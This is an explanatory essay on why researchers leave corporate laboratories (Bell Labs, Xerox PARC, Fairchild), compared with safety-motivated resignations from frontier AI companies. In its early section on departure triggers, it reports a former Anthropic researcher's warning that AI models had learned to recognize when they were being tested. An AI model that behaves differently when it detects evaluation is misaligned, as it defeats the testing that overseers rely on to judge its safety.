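# Why researchers leave corporate laboratories, and whether departures from AI companies over safety follow the same pattern

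## Spin-outs, exoduses and the question about AI companies

A corporate research laboratory is the part of a company where scientists and engineers do work that may contribute to its products years later, or not at all. Researchers often leave these laboratories, usually one at a time and with little outside notice. Occasionally many leave within a few years, or a handful leave together and found a company that outgrows the old one. Historians and economists have studied these departures for decades, and they often discuss the same three American cases.

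In 1957 eight leading employees of Shockley Semiconductor, a transistor company in California, left to found Fairchild Semiconductor. They had fallen out with William Shockley, the head of Shockley Semiconductor, over silicon transistors and his management.

Around 1980, scientists began to leave the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a lab owned by the copier company Xerox, where they had invented much of what became desktop computing. Some thought Xerox was selling their inventions too slowly or in the wrong form.

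Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, lost many of its scientists in the decades after AT&T's court-ordered break-up took effect on 1 January 1984. Money for open-ended research grew scarcer, and many of those who left went where they could continue it.

Researchers left Bell Labs and Xerox PARC for different reasons, although people often describe both as cases of a company changing its research priorities and losing its best people. That description fits Bell Labs well enough, but the PARC scientists complained that Xerox had changed too little, and they wanted it to commercialize more of their work. A physicist who leaves because the company has stopped funding physics has the opposite complaint from an engineer who leaves because the company will not sell his machine, so a manager who fixed one problem might well make the other worse.

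In 2021 a group of employees left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, pledging, according to Global News, to take a more safety-centric approach to AI. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in July 2026 over a Pentagon deal that in his view lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* mentions both departures among several such cases. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026).

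Leike's complaint sounds a little like those at Bell Labs after the divestiture, but Coxon's has no obvious parallel there. He objected to the danger that his employer's success might bring to everybody else, not to budget cuts or ignored inventions.

### Terms

A spin-out is a new organization founded by people who left an existing one, called the parent, which does not own it. Economists often call this a "spinoff". *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) limits the term to firms that employees of an established company found in the same industry. *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2004), a study of disk-drive makers, also requires that no established company in the industry hold shares in the new one.

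Spin-outs are quite common. They made up around 20% of new entrants in the industries that Thompson and Klepper reviewed in *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (2005). In Brazil between 1995 and 2001, they made up between one-sixth and one-third of all new private firms, according to *Employee Spinoffs and Other Entrants* (Hirakawa, Muendler and Rauch, 2010). The share depends on whether a spin-out is defined as a firm whose director came from a parent firm in the same industry, or as one that drew a quarter of its employees from a single parent.

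A licensed spin-off is a new company that the parent helped to set up by licensing its patents, providing equipment or taking shares. In 1980 a married couple at Hughes, mainly a defense contractor, founded one based on laser technology that they had patented there but Hughes did not want to develop. Some companies fall between a spin-off and a spin-out. Robert Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet office network at PARC, left Xerox on his own initiative in 1979 and later persuaded it to license the patents to him for $1,000 (Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, 2002, *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation*). A parent that holds shares usually has a say in the company, and this may matter a good deal. In *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies*, Chesbrough studied 35 companies that came out of Xerox's laboratories and found that the larger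 Xerox's initial shareholding, the worse the company tended to do later. Xerox may have kept the biggest stakes in ventures that would have struggled anyway, so the correlation does not establish what effect the stake had.

An exodus is the departure of many researchers from one laboratory within a few years, whether they start companies or simply move to universities and rivals. Basic research aims to understand something, with no particular product in view. A turn to products is a company's decision to judge and fund its research by how much that research contributes to goods and services it will soon sell. A company can make such a turn and still leave good inventions unused, which is one reason to treat Bell Labs and PARC as separate cases. A strategic disagreement is a dispute inside an organization over what it should build or how its leaders should run it.

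The AI cases require two more terms. A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is one that trains the most capable general AI models. A safety-motivated departure is a resignation whose stated main reason is that the employer handles the risks of AI badly. The stated reason may not be the actual one.

Vesting and non-compete clauses affect how easily employees can leave. Companies often pay researchers partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees own them only after staying for a set time and forfeit them if they leave sooner. A non-compete clause forbids an employee to join or found a competitor for some time after leaving, and some American states restrict its enforcement.

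### Four questions to ask of every case

What changed at the laboratory? What direction did the researchers who left want it to take? Where did they go, and what could they do there that they could not do before?

Departures often have a trigger. Klepper and Thompson collected results from a range of industries and found that firms produce more spin-outs around the time another company acquires them, particularly one from a different industry. A new chief executive from outside has a similar effect. But not every departure has a trigger of this kind. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon described a change in the technology more than in Anthropic's conduct. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it do so. He also pointed out that the models had learned to recognize when someone was testing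 them.

The phrase "disagreed with management" covers researchers who left for different reasons. They may have wanted to get to market faster, or to spend more years on research with no foreseeable market. Some of the AI researchers wanted their employers to do much the same work, but more slowly and with more checks.

Where a researcher goes next is the easiest of these things to establish, and it can correct a hasty reading of their parting statement. Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in early 2026 with a warning about "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from AI. He went to OpenAI as its Head of Preparedness, VKTR reported, though someone who heard only the warning might have expected him to leave the industry.

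It is hardest to say what the new place allows. An engineer whose design was rejected can build it elsewhere, but someone who resigns in order to criticize may already have been able to speak from inside, at least if he was senior. Nolan reported that two senior people at Anthropic publicly backed parts of Coxon's warning while they still worked there: Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), and Samuel Marks, who leads a team called Cognitive Oversight. Leaving may instead have made Coxon more believable. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from talking up Anthropic's valuation.

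### Five competing explanations

- The company cut its research or redirected it, and researchers left to continue the work elsewhere.
- The company did not use its research, and the people who had done it left to put it to use.
- People inside the organization disagreed over its direction, and those who lost the argument left.
- Opportunity outside grew, through investors' money, better pay or looser legal restrictions, and staying became the worse offer.
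- The departure was a protest about risks that the employer's work imposes on other people.

The economic theories that Klepper and Thompson reviewed are mostly about unused research and outside opportunity. In some models, an employee discovers something valuable and keeps it quiet because the firm cannot credibly promise to reward him for handing it over. In others, everybody in the firm knows about the discovery, but it is worth more to a new firm, either because it would reduce the existing firm's sales or because the managers are not competent to judge it. In a third group, employees learn the trade from a successful employer and then start their own firms. Klepper and Thompson thought all of these models were incomplete, because in the cases they looked at, managers had often heard the idea and turned it down, and the people who believed in it left in frustration. In their own theory,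 the disagreement itself causes employees to leave.

None of these models accounts for protest. They explain why people found firms in their old employer's industry, but someone who resigns to warn the public may not found a firm at all. That omission is reasonable in theories built for car makers and chip companies, but it means they cannot simply be applied to the AI cases.

More than one explanation can also be true of the same departure. Charles Sporck, the head of production at Fairchild, left in 1967 for National Semiconductor. Klepper and Thompson give two reasons for his move, stock options and conflict with the parent company, and nobody can now say how much each mattered. Timing helps a little in telling the explanations apart. If researchers left because of a cut, the departures should follow the cut, and the researchers should take up similar work elsewhere. If opportunity drew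 them out, departures should rise when outside money does, even at laboratories where nothing has changed. A protester should be willing to lose something by going. Whether he then joins another company doing the same thing is a weaker test, because a person can sincerely believe that a more careful competitor would make the whole industry safer. The founders of Anthropic presented their company in roughly those terms.

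### What founders remember and what letters leave out

Much of the evidence about motives in the older cases comes from the people who left. Klepper and Thompson say that their short case histories rest on historical accounts and the founders' own testimony. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom base their account of 3Com mainly on a July 1999 interview with its founder, Metcalfe, twenty years after he left Xerox. Within a year of that interview, the stock market valued 3Com at about 30% more than Xerox. A founder in that position has good reason to remember that he foresaw what his bosses did not, and the bosses have less reason to tell the story at all. *Graceful Exits and Missed Opportunities* (Chesbrough, 2002) describes a series of deliberate policies that Xerox used to handle the companies that left, and disputes the common view that Xerox simply let its technology go.

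Interviews and market records can support different conclusions, as they did for disk drives. Thompson and Klepper describe a study by Clayton Christensen, a management scholar, that drew on more than 60 interviews with executives. He found that the leading manufacturers had built prototypes of smaller drives but dropped them when their customers showed little interest, and that frustrated engineers then left and pioneered the drives themselves. Two other researchers, King and Tucci, examined which firms entered the new markets and found that more experienced firms were more likely to enter at every point in time. Thompson and Klepper conclude that Christensen's pattern was not general. It may still hold for the famous spin-outs that he was explaining.

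Famous cases can mislead because people choose cases for study after they know how the cases ended. Of the 725 firms that entered the car industry through 1966, about 145, or a fifth, were spin-outs. Klepper examined the 13 that went on to produce leading makes, and traced nine of them to disagreements inside the parent company. The founders of the more than 130 others may have had quite different reasons for leaving. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom chose six of the 35 Xerox companies and said that the six were not representative; four of the six had created significant value. Books seldom cover engineers whose employers were right to reject their ideas. When people say that a company lost its best researchers, they are partly judging by what those researchers achieved later.

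The parent companies in these stories are unusual too. Better-performing firms produce more spin-outs, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that investors more readily trust founders from prestigious employers. A long list of departures from a famous laboratory is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that something had gone wrong there.

People write resignation letters when they leave, so they have had less time to improve the story in memory, but the letters contain only the reasons they chose to give. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left in February 2026, partly because he wanted to study poetry. His letter described a world in peril from a series of interconnected crises and the difficulty of letting one's values govern one's actions. Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, called it "painfully devoid of specifics". That description is fair, but a farewell to colleagues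 is unlikely to list specific complaints, and Sharma explained in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly and had not expected so many people to read the letter.

Longer accounts tend to come later, when memory is again a problem. Shaya Zarkesh, who had led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, published his reasons about three months after he quit. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) wrote that he had left "in part" because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence. He acknowledged that hundreds of conversations since then had shifted his perspective and strengthened some of the reservations that had led him to leave, so the letter mixes his reasons for leaving in the summer with what he had come to think by November.

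Employers also sometimes ask recruits to state their reasons for joining. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, according to Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*. The recruits may be sincere, but a reason given at a new employer's request is not quite independent evidence of why someone moved.

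Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he kept his equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes it more likely that he meant what he wrote, because a sacrifice is harder to fake than a statement, but it has no bearing on whether he was right about the danger.

The leavers' own words, even if sincere, also cannot show why they left when others did not. Hubinger was still at Anthropic when he wrote that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Nolan reported that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. Only a small number of people have resigned publicly over such fears. Worry about the technology cannot be the whole explanation if so many worried people stay.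 The difference may be an offer elsewhere, vested shares, a quarrel with a manager, or a different guess about where one person can do some good.

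## Bell Labs, where research was cut and redirected

Bell Labs best supports the view that researchers leave when their company turns to products. For decades its physicists chose their own problems, and other scientists judged the results. Later, managers asked what the work did for the business, and by 2008 the company had largely given up basic physics.

Dick Slusher spent 41 years at Bell Labs before moving to the Georgia Institute of Technology. For 30 of those years, Feder reported in *The bell tolls for Bell Labs* (2008), his one criterion was "Do good physics". After that, managers wanted physicists to see whether they could help the company, and eventually to work on something that would attract outside funding.

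*The decline of unfettered research* (Odlyzko, 1995) retells a story about Bell Labs' influence on research at other companies. In 1956, a new physicist at General Electric learned that he could work on whatever he liked and asked how his supervisor would judge him at the end of the year. The supervisor said he would call the people at Bell and ask.

### How telephone customers paid for physics

Until 1984 AT&T owned most of the American telephone system, including the local companies, the long-distance network, the equipment maker Western Electric and Bell Labs. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) puts its share at more than 85% of local service and 82% of telephone equipment. Regulators controlled its prices. As a public utility AT&T earned a fixed return on its investments, and research counted as an investment, according to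 *What Has Happened to Research at Industrial Laboratories?* (Fowler). Research spending reduces an ordinary company's profit, at least for some years, but AT&T could recover it from its customers, who had no other provider. MIT Technology Review called this a "research tax" on every phone call and sale.

Research managers also didn't have to get their funding from people who needed a product. William Brinkman, a physicist who ran research at Bell Labs in 2000 and 2001, recalled that managers used to take their proposals to AT&T's headquarters in New York every year and come back with a reasonable budget (Hochheiser, 2006, *Interview of William Brinkman*).

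Research was always a small part of Bell Labs. In the late 1990s the labs employed about 24,000 people, of whom about 1,300 did research and most of the others developed products. The famous loss of scientists was therefore from a group of perhaps one or two thousand, and accounts of it often cover only the physicists.

### From the break-up to the last four physicists

The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974 for using its control of local lines to shut out competitors. They settled in January 1982, and on 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local companies, which became seven regional ones. These set up a joint research arm, Bellcore, and some Bell Labs researchers moved there. AT&T kept the rest of Bell Labs, the long-distance network and Western Electric, but it had to compete for the profits that paid for research. The regional companies could now buy equipment from anyone, and the share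 they bought from Western Electric fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

Few researchers noticed much change at first. Norman Wilson joined the computing group behind the Unix operating system in 1984, just after the break-up. Wilson (2020) recalled in *AT&T Research* that morale was good and managers stayed out of the way, and he saw no real decline until around 1990. Begley (1988) reported in *Inside Bell Labs* that researchers had never felt freer, although some laboratory heads and a prominent former manager already saw major changes. Watzinger and Schnitzer cite a 1989 magazine report that AT&T's annual spending on research and development had risen from about $2 billion at the break-up to about $2.7 billion in 1988, and that basic research still received about 10% of the Labs' budget.

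The pressure came around 1989, when AT&T divided itself into business units, each responsible for its own profit or loss, and began to charge them for research in proportion to their development work. Brinkman told Hochheiser that the heads of the units then came to the researchers' offices to ask what they were getting for the money. At one meeting Arno Penzias, who ran research, complained that his directors were not doing enough for the units. One of them replied that they knew nothing about the units, and Penzias then assigned each director to a unit.

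The bills also showed that much of the research money went into semiconductors and the physics behind them, while most of AT&T's revenue came from carrying calls. Brinkman remembered one family of semiconductors that had research groups at several sites but sales of perhaps $50 million a year. Over the next few years, managers cut research on robotics and superconductivity and added software and networking. Physical science fell from about 80% of research to about half by the late 1990s.

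Brinkman said that the research budget stayed fairly level through all this, but that the company changed what it expected in return. The budget may have been less steady for the physicists. *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks* (Physics Today, 2001) reports that their numbers fell in a market pinch in the early 1990s.

Bellcore had a similar problem. Its owners, the seven regional companies, became less willing to share a laboratory as they began to compete with one another, and in the mid-1990s they decided to sell it. By then, senior researchers had been quietly leaving for several years, as Hoke reported in *Bellcore May Find New Life After Sale*.

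In September 1995 AT&T announced that it would split again, this time voluntarily. The equipment business became Lucent Technologies in 1996 and took most of Bell Labs with it. About a quarter of the researchers stayed with AT&T in a new organization, AT&T Labs. Lucent kept most of the physicists and chemists, while AT&T wanted the computer scientists, mathematicians and speech experts. Analysts expected no further cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Restructuring Won't Affect Role of Research and Development Arm*.

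For a few years, research at Bell Labs seemed to be doing well under Lucent. Lucent's chairman promised it 1% of revenue, which came to about $350 million a year. MIT Technology Review described a "remarkable resurgence" in the late 1990s. The laboratory that did most of the long-range physics had about 140 researchers, and nearly half of its work was aimed more than twenty years ahead. One of its scientists studied how slugs learn smells, and another, Tony Tyson, mapped dark matter.

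The promise tied research to Lucent's sales, which collapsed with the telecommunications market after 2000. To survive, Lucent spun off its office telephone business as Avaya and its chip business as Agere, and sold its optical fibre business. Each step reduced the revenue that paid for research and removed the company's reason to study some branch of physics. Philip Platzman, a theorist who had been at Bell Labs for 41 years, asked what he was supposed to do with a good idea about fibre optics when there was practically no one down the hall to discuss it with.

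AT&T Labs shrank as well. In January 2002 it let go about 200 scientists, nearly half of its core research staff, according to The Star-Ledger's *Talent leak drains AT&T think tank* (2004). AT&T's research and development spending fell from $550 million in 1999 to $254 million in 2002.

The French company Alcatel took over Lucent at the end of 2006. Physics Today's *Bell Labs parent merges into communications giant* (2007) reported that researchers were waiting to see what Alcatel would do. In February 2008 the new owner closed a silicon fabrication facility that materials scientists had used, and by August only four scientists remained in the fundamental physics department, according to Laser Focus World's *Staff says Bell Labs has ended basic physics research* (2008). Gee Rittenhouse, the head of research, replied that fundamental work had moved to mathematics, computer science, networking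 and wireless. He said that some 20% of the 850 staff, or about 170 people, were doing undirected research.

| Date | Group | Researchers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | Physical sciences | 300 to 400 | Physics Today |
| 1995 | Basic research, all fields | about 1,500 | Los Angeles Times |
| About 1998 | All research | about 1,300 | MIT Technology Review |
| A few years before 2001 | Basic research in physical sciences | about 110 | Physics Today |
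| 1999 | All research | about 1,200 | Physics Today |
| 2001 | Basic research in physical sciences | about 60 | Physics Today |
| 2001 | All research | about 600 | Physics Today |
| 2007 | Physical sciences | about 100 | Physics Today |
| 2008 | Fundamental physics | 4 | Laser Focus World |

These figures cover different groups, so they do not form a single series. The number of physical scientists did not rise from 60 to 100 after 2001. The larger figure probably includes people who had moved to applied work. The starting point is also uncertain, since some estimates put the peak in physical sciences at about 800.

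### Resignations, layoffs and transfers

Most of the researchers Bell Labs lost between 1999 and 2001 did not choose to leave. Brinkman told Hochheiser that he removed about 400 of roughly 1,200 people in 2001 through layoffs, buyouts and forced retirements. About 50 more went with the fibre business. Those 450 make up three-quarters of the fall in headcount, not counting anyone who went to Agere. Agere had taken on 275 former Bell Labs scientists and soon laid off many of them. These cuts show what happens to research when a company runs out of money, but they are poor evidence about why researchers decide to leave.

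The resignations of the early 1990s are better evidence, because the company was changing what researchers worked on while the overall budget held up. MIT Technology Review reported that morale plummeted and scores of veteran researchers quit. So many went to the University of California, Santa Barbara, that their old colleagues called it Bell Labs West. Alan Gelperin, the slug researcher, stayed and was happy to work on applications, including an electronic nose he designed that let a checkout machine tell broccoli from lettuce. But he said some of his colleagues "just didn't want to be bothered".

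Brinkman agreed that some people who disliked applied work had left, but he recalled no major exodus before 2000. Both accounts may be accurate. Scores of resignations would hardly change a headcount of more than a thousand researchers, but they could still include many of the people outsiders had heard of. Brinkman was also speaking after the cuts of 2001, and earlier departures would look minor by comparison.

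He mentioned one departure with a different cause, a disagreement over strategy. Kumar Patel, a senior manager, wanted to set up another semiconductor laboratory while Brinkman and Penzias were trying to consolidate the existing ones. His colleagues rejected the plan, and he left for California.

The resignations from AT&T Labs after the layoffs of January 2002 are the best documented. People who left told The Star-Ledger that they had lost esteemed colleagues and the company had cut long-range research and restricted travel and publication. About 80% of the work had once been aimed eight to ten years ahead, but AT&T now wanted results in 18 to 24 months. Lorrie Cranor, a privacy researcher, paid her own way to present a paper. She said managers pressed for work that would affect the business immediately, while assuring researchers that they understood the value of other research. Avi Rubin,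 a security expert, struggled to get permission to publish a paper and decided to leave when a co-worker lost his job. Peter Shor, who had shown how a quantum computer might break the most secure encryption, felt isolated after the departures and went to MIT.

For some researchers, the final reason to leave was the end of free espresso. The loss was trivial in itself, but it may have seemed significant to people who had just watched half the laboratory go.

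In these cases the research cuts and the shift to products happened together, so we cannot tell which drove people out. By 2008 it was also doubtful whether resignations were voluntary. Vladimir Aksyuk, who left Bell Labs that May, said many scientists had looked for other work to avoid redundancy.

### Where they went, and why few founded companies

The physicists mostly went to universities. Federico Capasso, who had headed physical research, moved to Harvard in 2003, and Tyson moved to the University of California, Davis. Others went to University College London and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Several computer scientists also moved to universities. Rubin joined Johns Hopkins, Cranor went to Carnegie Mellon, and Bjarne Stroustrup, the inventor of C++, left for Texas A&M.

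But researchers whose work had a commercial use could find another company to pay for it, which people who studied electron gases generally could not. Some computer scientists went to Microsoft or Google. Ron Brachman, an artificial intelligence researcher, left AT&T Labs for the Pentagon's research agency in 2002 and was about to open a laboratory for Yahoo in 2005. A former colleague expected Yahoo's research budget to be about as large as that of AT&T Labs in its best years. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work he did at Bell Labs in the 1980s, later led AI research at Meta and eventually left that company too. Silicon engineers from Agere went to firms across the country.

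Outside offers probably did not prompt the 2002 departures from AT&T Labs, because even its well-known machine-learning group took many months to find new positions after the cuts. A contributor to Communications of the ACM recalled that slow search when Yahoo later made cuts of its own. He expected his colleagues to have a much easier time, because by then companies everywhere wanted machine-learning researchers.

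Few of the scientists named in these accounts founded anything. One who did was Sandy Fraser, who had persuaded AT&T to create AT&T Labs. He left in 2002 and started a research firm. Lucent produced about 20 new companies in five years through a venture group that looked for inventions Lucent did not plan to use. These companies were licensed spin-offs, or close to it. They turned existing results into products and were not meant to let physicists continue their research.

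A physicist who wanted to do that in a company of his own would have needed investors, and he had little to offer them. His results appeared in journals, where competitors could read them for free. Even a useful discovery could take too long to make money. Fowler points out that in 1955, seven years after its invention, the transistor was used mainly in hearing aids. He thought basic patents were often worthless because a revolutionary invention needs 10 to 15 years to make a real economic impact. AT&T could wait that long because its customers were paying. William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, had left Bell Labs to start a company, but he had a device to manufacture.

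The break-up made room for new firms. The number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987, and some of the founders may well have been Bell engineers. If so, they left to sell something, so their departures have a different explanation.

### How much the break-up explains

Tyson told Physics Today in 2007 that Bell Labs could do its science because a monopoly owned it, and that it had been "going downhill continuously" since 1984. About nine years earlier, while still at Bell Labs, he had said that conditions for discovery might be better than at any time since the 1950s. Similarly, Capasso called Bell Labs the world's strongest industrial laboratory in 2001, but in 2008, by then at Harvard, he said that companies could no longer afford research beyond their business horizon.

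The later statements benefit from hindsight. They may also be more candid, because Bell Labs staff in 2001 spoke to reporters with a press officer in the room and, as Physics Today reported, sounded more cheerful than those who spoke alone. Records from the time show that the lab declined in steps, with a recovery in the middle, and contain little sign of damage to research in the first five years. Scores of scientists left after the company began charging its business units for research, and hundreds lost their jobs or changed employer when Lucent's revenue collapsed. A company that turns to products can therefore lose researchers without being short of money, which is relevant to the AI companies because their research spending has generally been rising.

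Watzinger and Schnitzer also found no early collapse. To estimate what Bell would have patented without the breakup, they used a weighted mix of IBM, Kodak and General Electric that had filed patents at about the same rate as Bell before 1982. From 1982 to 1990, Bell's successor companies filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this estimate, or 24% of Bell's earlier average. But they filed about 16 more of the patents that later inventors cited most, an increase of 37%. Patenting by all American inventors in Bell's fields rose by 19% relative to similar technologies, because other companies patented more.

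That is good evidence that the break-up helped telecommunications, but weaker evidence about the physicists. Much of their work was never meant to be patented, and the figures stop in 1990, just as Wilson was beginning to see the decline. Fowler reports that the number of papers AT&T submitted to two leading physics journals halved between 1984 and 1994. That drop may not all reflect departures, because a physicist who stayed but switched to helping a business unit would also have stopped submitting papers.

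IBM also cut its research, although it was not broken up. The government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the same day in January 1982 that it announced AT&T's break-up. IBM had paid for basic physics out of its enormous profits on mainframe computers. Those profits began to fall in the mid-1980s, new managers cut research sharply in 1993, and the physical sciences department at its main laboratory shrank by half in about three years. Many of the department's scientists took early retirement or university posts. Despite their different legal histories, the two companies gave up much the same research within a few years of each other, after each had lost a market that it dominated. AT&T lost its market through a court order, but it could probably have lost it in other ways.

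Odlyzko, a mathematician then at Bell Labs, blamed changes in science itself. So many laboratories now did research that a company could seldom keep a discovery to itself. Xerox had exploited photocopying almost alone for two decades, but when IBM researchers announced a new class of superconductors in the 1980s, other groups made important further discoveries within weeks. Technology was also improving so steadily that an invention that made a chip 25% better gave a company about six months' lead. And companies could earn so much by applying what was already known that they had little reason to pay for more research. Odlyzko thought that money and short-sighted managers explained too little. Investors were evidently willing to wait for returns from technology, since they had just valued Netscape, a web browser maker with less than $20 million in total sales and no profits, at $2 billion.

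His argument helps explain why hardly any other company took over the physics that AT&T and IBM dropped, and so why the physicists went to universities. It explains the timing much less well, because a slow change in the nature of research should have produced a slow decline, and the largest losses at Bell Labs came within about two years of Lucent's collapse. Odlyzko moved to AT&T Labs in the split, sensed trouble there in 2001 and left to head a technology centre at the University of Minnesota.

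## Xerox PARC, where research was not turned into products

Most of the physicists at Bell Labs wanted to continue their research and had nothing to sell. At Xerox PARC, many researchers had built working machines and programs, and they wanted Xerox to sell them. Some eventually left and sold them elsewhere.

*Entrepreneurial Spawning* (Gompers, Lerner and Scharfstein, 2003) describes a "Xerox view" of how new companies start, in which employees become founders because the large, bureaucratic company they work for will not fund the development of their ideas. Its managers may refuse because they are too set in their ways or cannot judge an idea outside their own business. They may also be right to refuse, because companies that expand into unrelated businesses often do worse in their existing ones.

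Xerox opened PARC in 1970. *A History of Silicon Valley* (Rao, 2013) reports that its chief scientist, Jack Goldman, had warned the executives that they would get nothing of business value for five years. By April 1973, PARC's researchers had a working personal computer, the Alto, with a mouse and a screen that could show windows and icons. They also built a laser printer and a network to connect the machines. They had planned to make 30 Altos. Xerox eventually made about 2,000, at a cost of $12,000 to $18,000 each, but never turned the Alto into a regular product.

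By 1976, engineers in Xerox's Systems Development Division, across the street from PARC, were turning PARC's inventions into products, above all an office computer called the Star. People who left in those years often complained about delay or about the terms on which Xerox would let others use an invention.

### Robert Metcalfe and Ethernet

Metcalfe designed Ethernet at PARC in 1973 with David Boggs, a graduate student. All the computers on the network shared one cable. A computer that detected another sending at the same moment stopped, waited a random time and tried again, so the network needed no central machine to direct traffic. The first version connected up to 256 computers along a mile of cable.

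Metcalfe left Xerox twice. In 1975 he went to Citibank to work on electronic funds transfer. Rao attributes the move partly to higher pay. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Robert Metcalfe* (2006), Metcalfe called it something like an early mid-life crisis, in which he changed his marriage, his city and his job at once. Seven months later David Liddle, a friend at the Systems Development Division, persuaded him to come back and work on the Star.

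Metcalfe left for good in 1979. In the Computer History Museum's *Interview of Robert “Bob” Metcalfe* (2010), which dates from 1988, the historian James Pelkey asked whether he had gone because Xerox was unwilling to commercialize his network software. Metcalfe gave a more personal reason. He was an engineering manager who wanted to learn the rest of the business, and he saw no way to do that from deep inside an engineering organization. He also hated failing, and he insisted that "WE, not they" were failing. The Star had been about two and a half years from shipping when he arrived in 1976, and it was still that far away when he left.

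By 2006 his explanation was simpler. He had heard of Steve Jobs and of Hewlett and Packard, and he assumed that people in Silicon Valley started companies. He said he had no particular company in mind when he left, although in the earlier interview he had discussed a plan he wrote in 1978, while still at Xerox, apparently for a company with another name.

The Computer History Museum's summary of the 1988 interview differs slightly from both versions, saying that Metcalfe left partly to free Ethernet from Xerox's "proprietary grasp". That motive would fit the Xerox view very well, but in 2006 Metcalfe described Xerox as "heaven on earth", said he had not felt constrained from publishing, and recalled little resistance when he later asked the company to open Ethernet to others. It seems more likely that he left because he was ambitious and the project was slow.

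### How Xerox came to license its network

After leaving, Metcalfe worked as a consultant for MIT and for Digital Equipment Corporation, a maker of mid-sized computers. In February 1979 Gordon Bell, Digital's head of engineering, wanted a network like Ethernet that would not infringe Xerox's patents, but Metcalfe was uncomfortable designing one. One of the two men then suggested that Digital ask Xerox to cooperate, though neither remembers who said it first.

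Metcalfe drafted the letter, and Bell revised it and sent it to three people at Xerox whom Metcalfe had picked. Xerox already bought Digital's computers, and Digital used Xerox's printing machinery. Metcalfe then discovered that Intel was looking for something to make with a new chip process, so he proposed an Ethernet chip and brought Intel in.

The companies' lawyers feared that a meeting would break antitrust law. Metcalfe telephoned his college roommate Howard Charney, a lawyer who had helped to sue IBM. Charney explained that the companies could meet if they did not discuss prices or territories and intended to publish a standard that anyone could use. Xerox, Digital and Intel announced their plan for such a standard in May 1980 and published the specifications that September.

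This plan helps explain why Xerox licensed the Ethernet patents to Metcalfe, a former employee, for only $1,000. Xerox needed cheap chips and wanted its printers and workstations to connect to Digital's computers, and a company selling compatible equipment helped with both. Metcalfe had founded that company, 3Com, in June 1979, once he expected the three companies to agree. In February 1981 he sold a third of it to investors for $1.1 million.

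Xerox was still keeping its higher-level network software secret in 1980, so 3Com's first software product used TCP/IP, a rival set of networking rules backed by the American government.

Metcalfe could also reach people he could never have reached as an employee. In eight years at Xerox he had never visited its headquarters, and he met the company's president in the week he left. He then spent months as an outsider arranging an agreement between three large companies. His consulting fees, and later contracts with General Electric and Exxon, kept 3Com going before investors put in any money.

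### John Warnock, Charles Geschke and a language for printers

Adobe is a better example of the Xerox view. In 1978 Geschke formed a laboratory at PARC for work on computer images, and Warnock joined him. They helped develop Interpress, a page-description language. With such a language, a computer sends the printer instructions for drawing the letters, curves and pictures on a page, and the printer calculates where to put each dot. The same file can therefore print on different machines if their makers all use the language.

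In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John Warnock, part 2 of 2* (2018), Warnock recalled that around 1981 or 1982 he and a colleague, Doug Wyatt, wrote a paper describing a general way to represent a printed page, including shapes, photographs, color and the masks that hide part of an image. This was essentially the model behind PostScript, the language that later made Adobe's fortune.

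In-plant Impressions reported that Warnock and Geschke spent two years lobbying Xerox to license or market Interpress. According to Entrepreneur's *Dr. Charles M. Geschke & John E. Warnock*, Interpress had won praise inside Xerox, but the company decided to keep it proprietary. Geschke complained to PC Week in 1987 that he did not see how anybody could make an industry-wide standard out of something proprietary. Some short accounts instead say that Xerox saw no value in Interpress, and the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation gives this as the reason the two men left.

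So Xerox valued the research and was ready to use it, but only for itself. Geschke and Warnock thought such a language had little value unless competitors adopted it too. They founded Adobe on 2 December 1982.

Warnock and Geschke left without a finished plan to sell a printer language. Their first idea was a copy-service business, which they quickly abandoned, and Apple later became their first big customer. The lack of a finished plan is evidence that they left out of frustration, as in Klepper and Thompson's theory of rejected ideas, rather than to pursue an opening in the market.

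Xerox gave away Ethernet in 1980 but refused to release Interpress soon afterwards, probably because it was a printing company. It needed other companies' chips and computers to make a network useful, but it sold its own printers, and a shared printer language would have helped competitors sell theirs. Keeping Interpress may have been a mistake, but the managers understood the product, so ignorance of computers doesn't easily explain their refusal.

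### Larry Tesler and the move to Apple

Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak founded Apple in 1976. Neither had worked at PARC, so Apple was not a spin-out. Gompers and colleagues list it among the companies that licensed Xerox's technology. People mistake it for a spin-out because PARC gave a demonstration to Jobs and some of his engineers in December 1979, and Apple later hired PARC researchers.

Xerox had bought a stake in Apple for about $1 million and wanted to work more closely with Jobs. Its corporate executives therefore pressed PARC's managers to show him the laboratory's work, hoping he would build some of it into a cheaper personal computer. According to the economist Josh Lerner, the stake would eventually have been worth $50 million.

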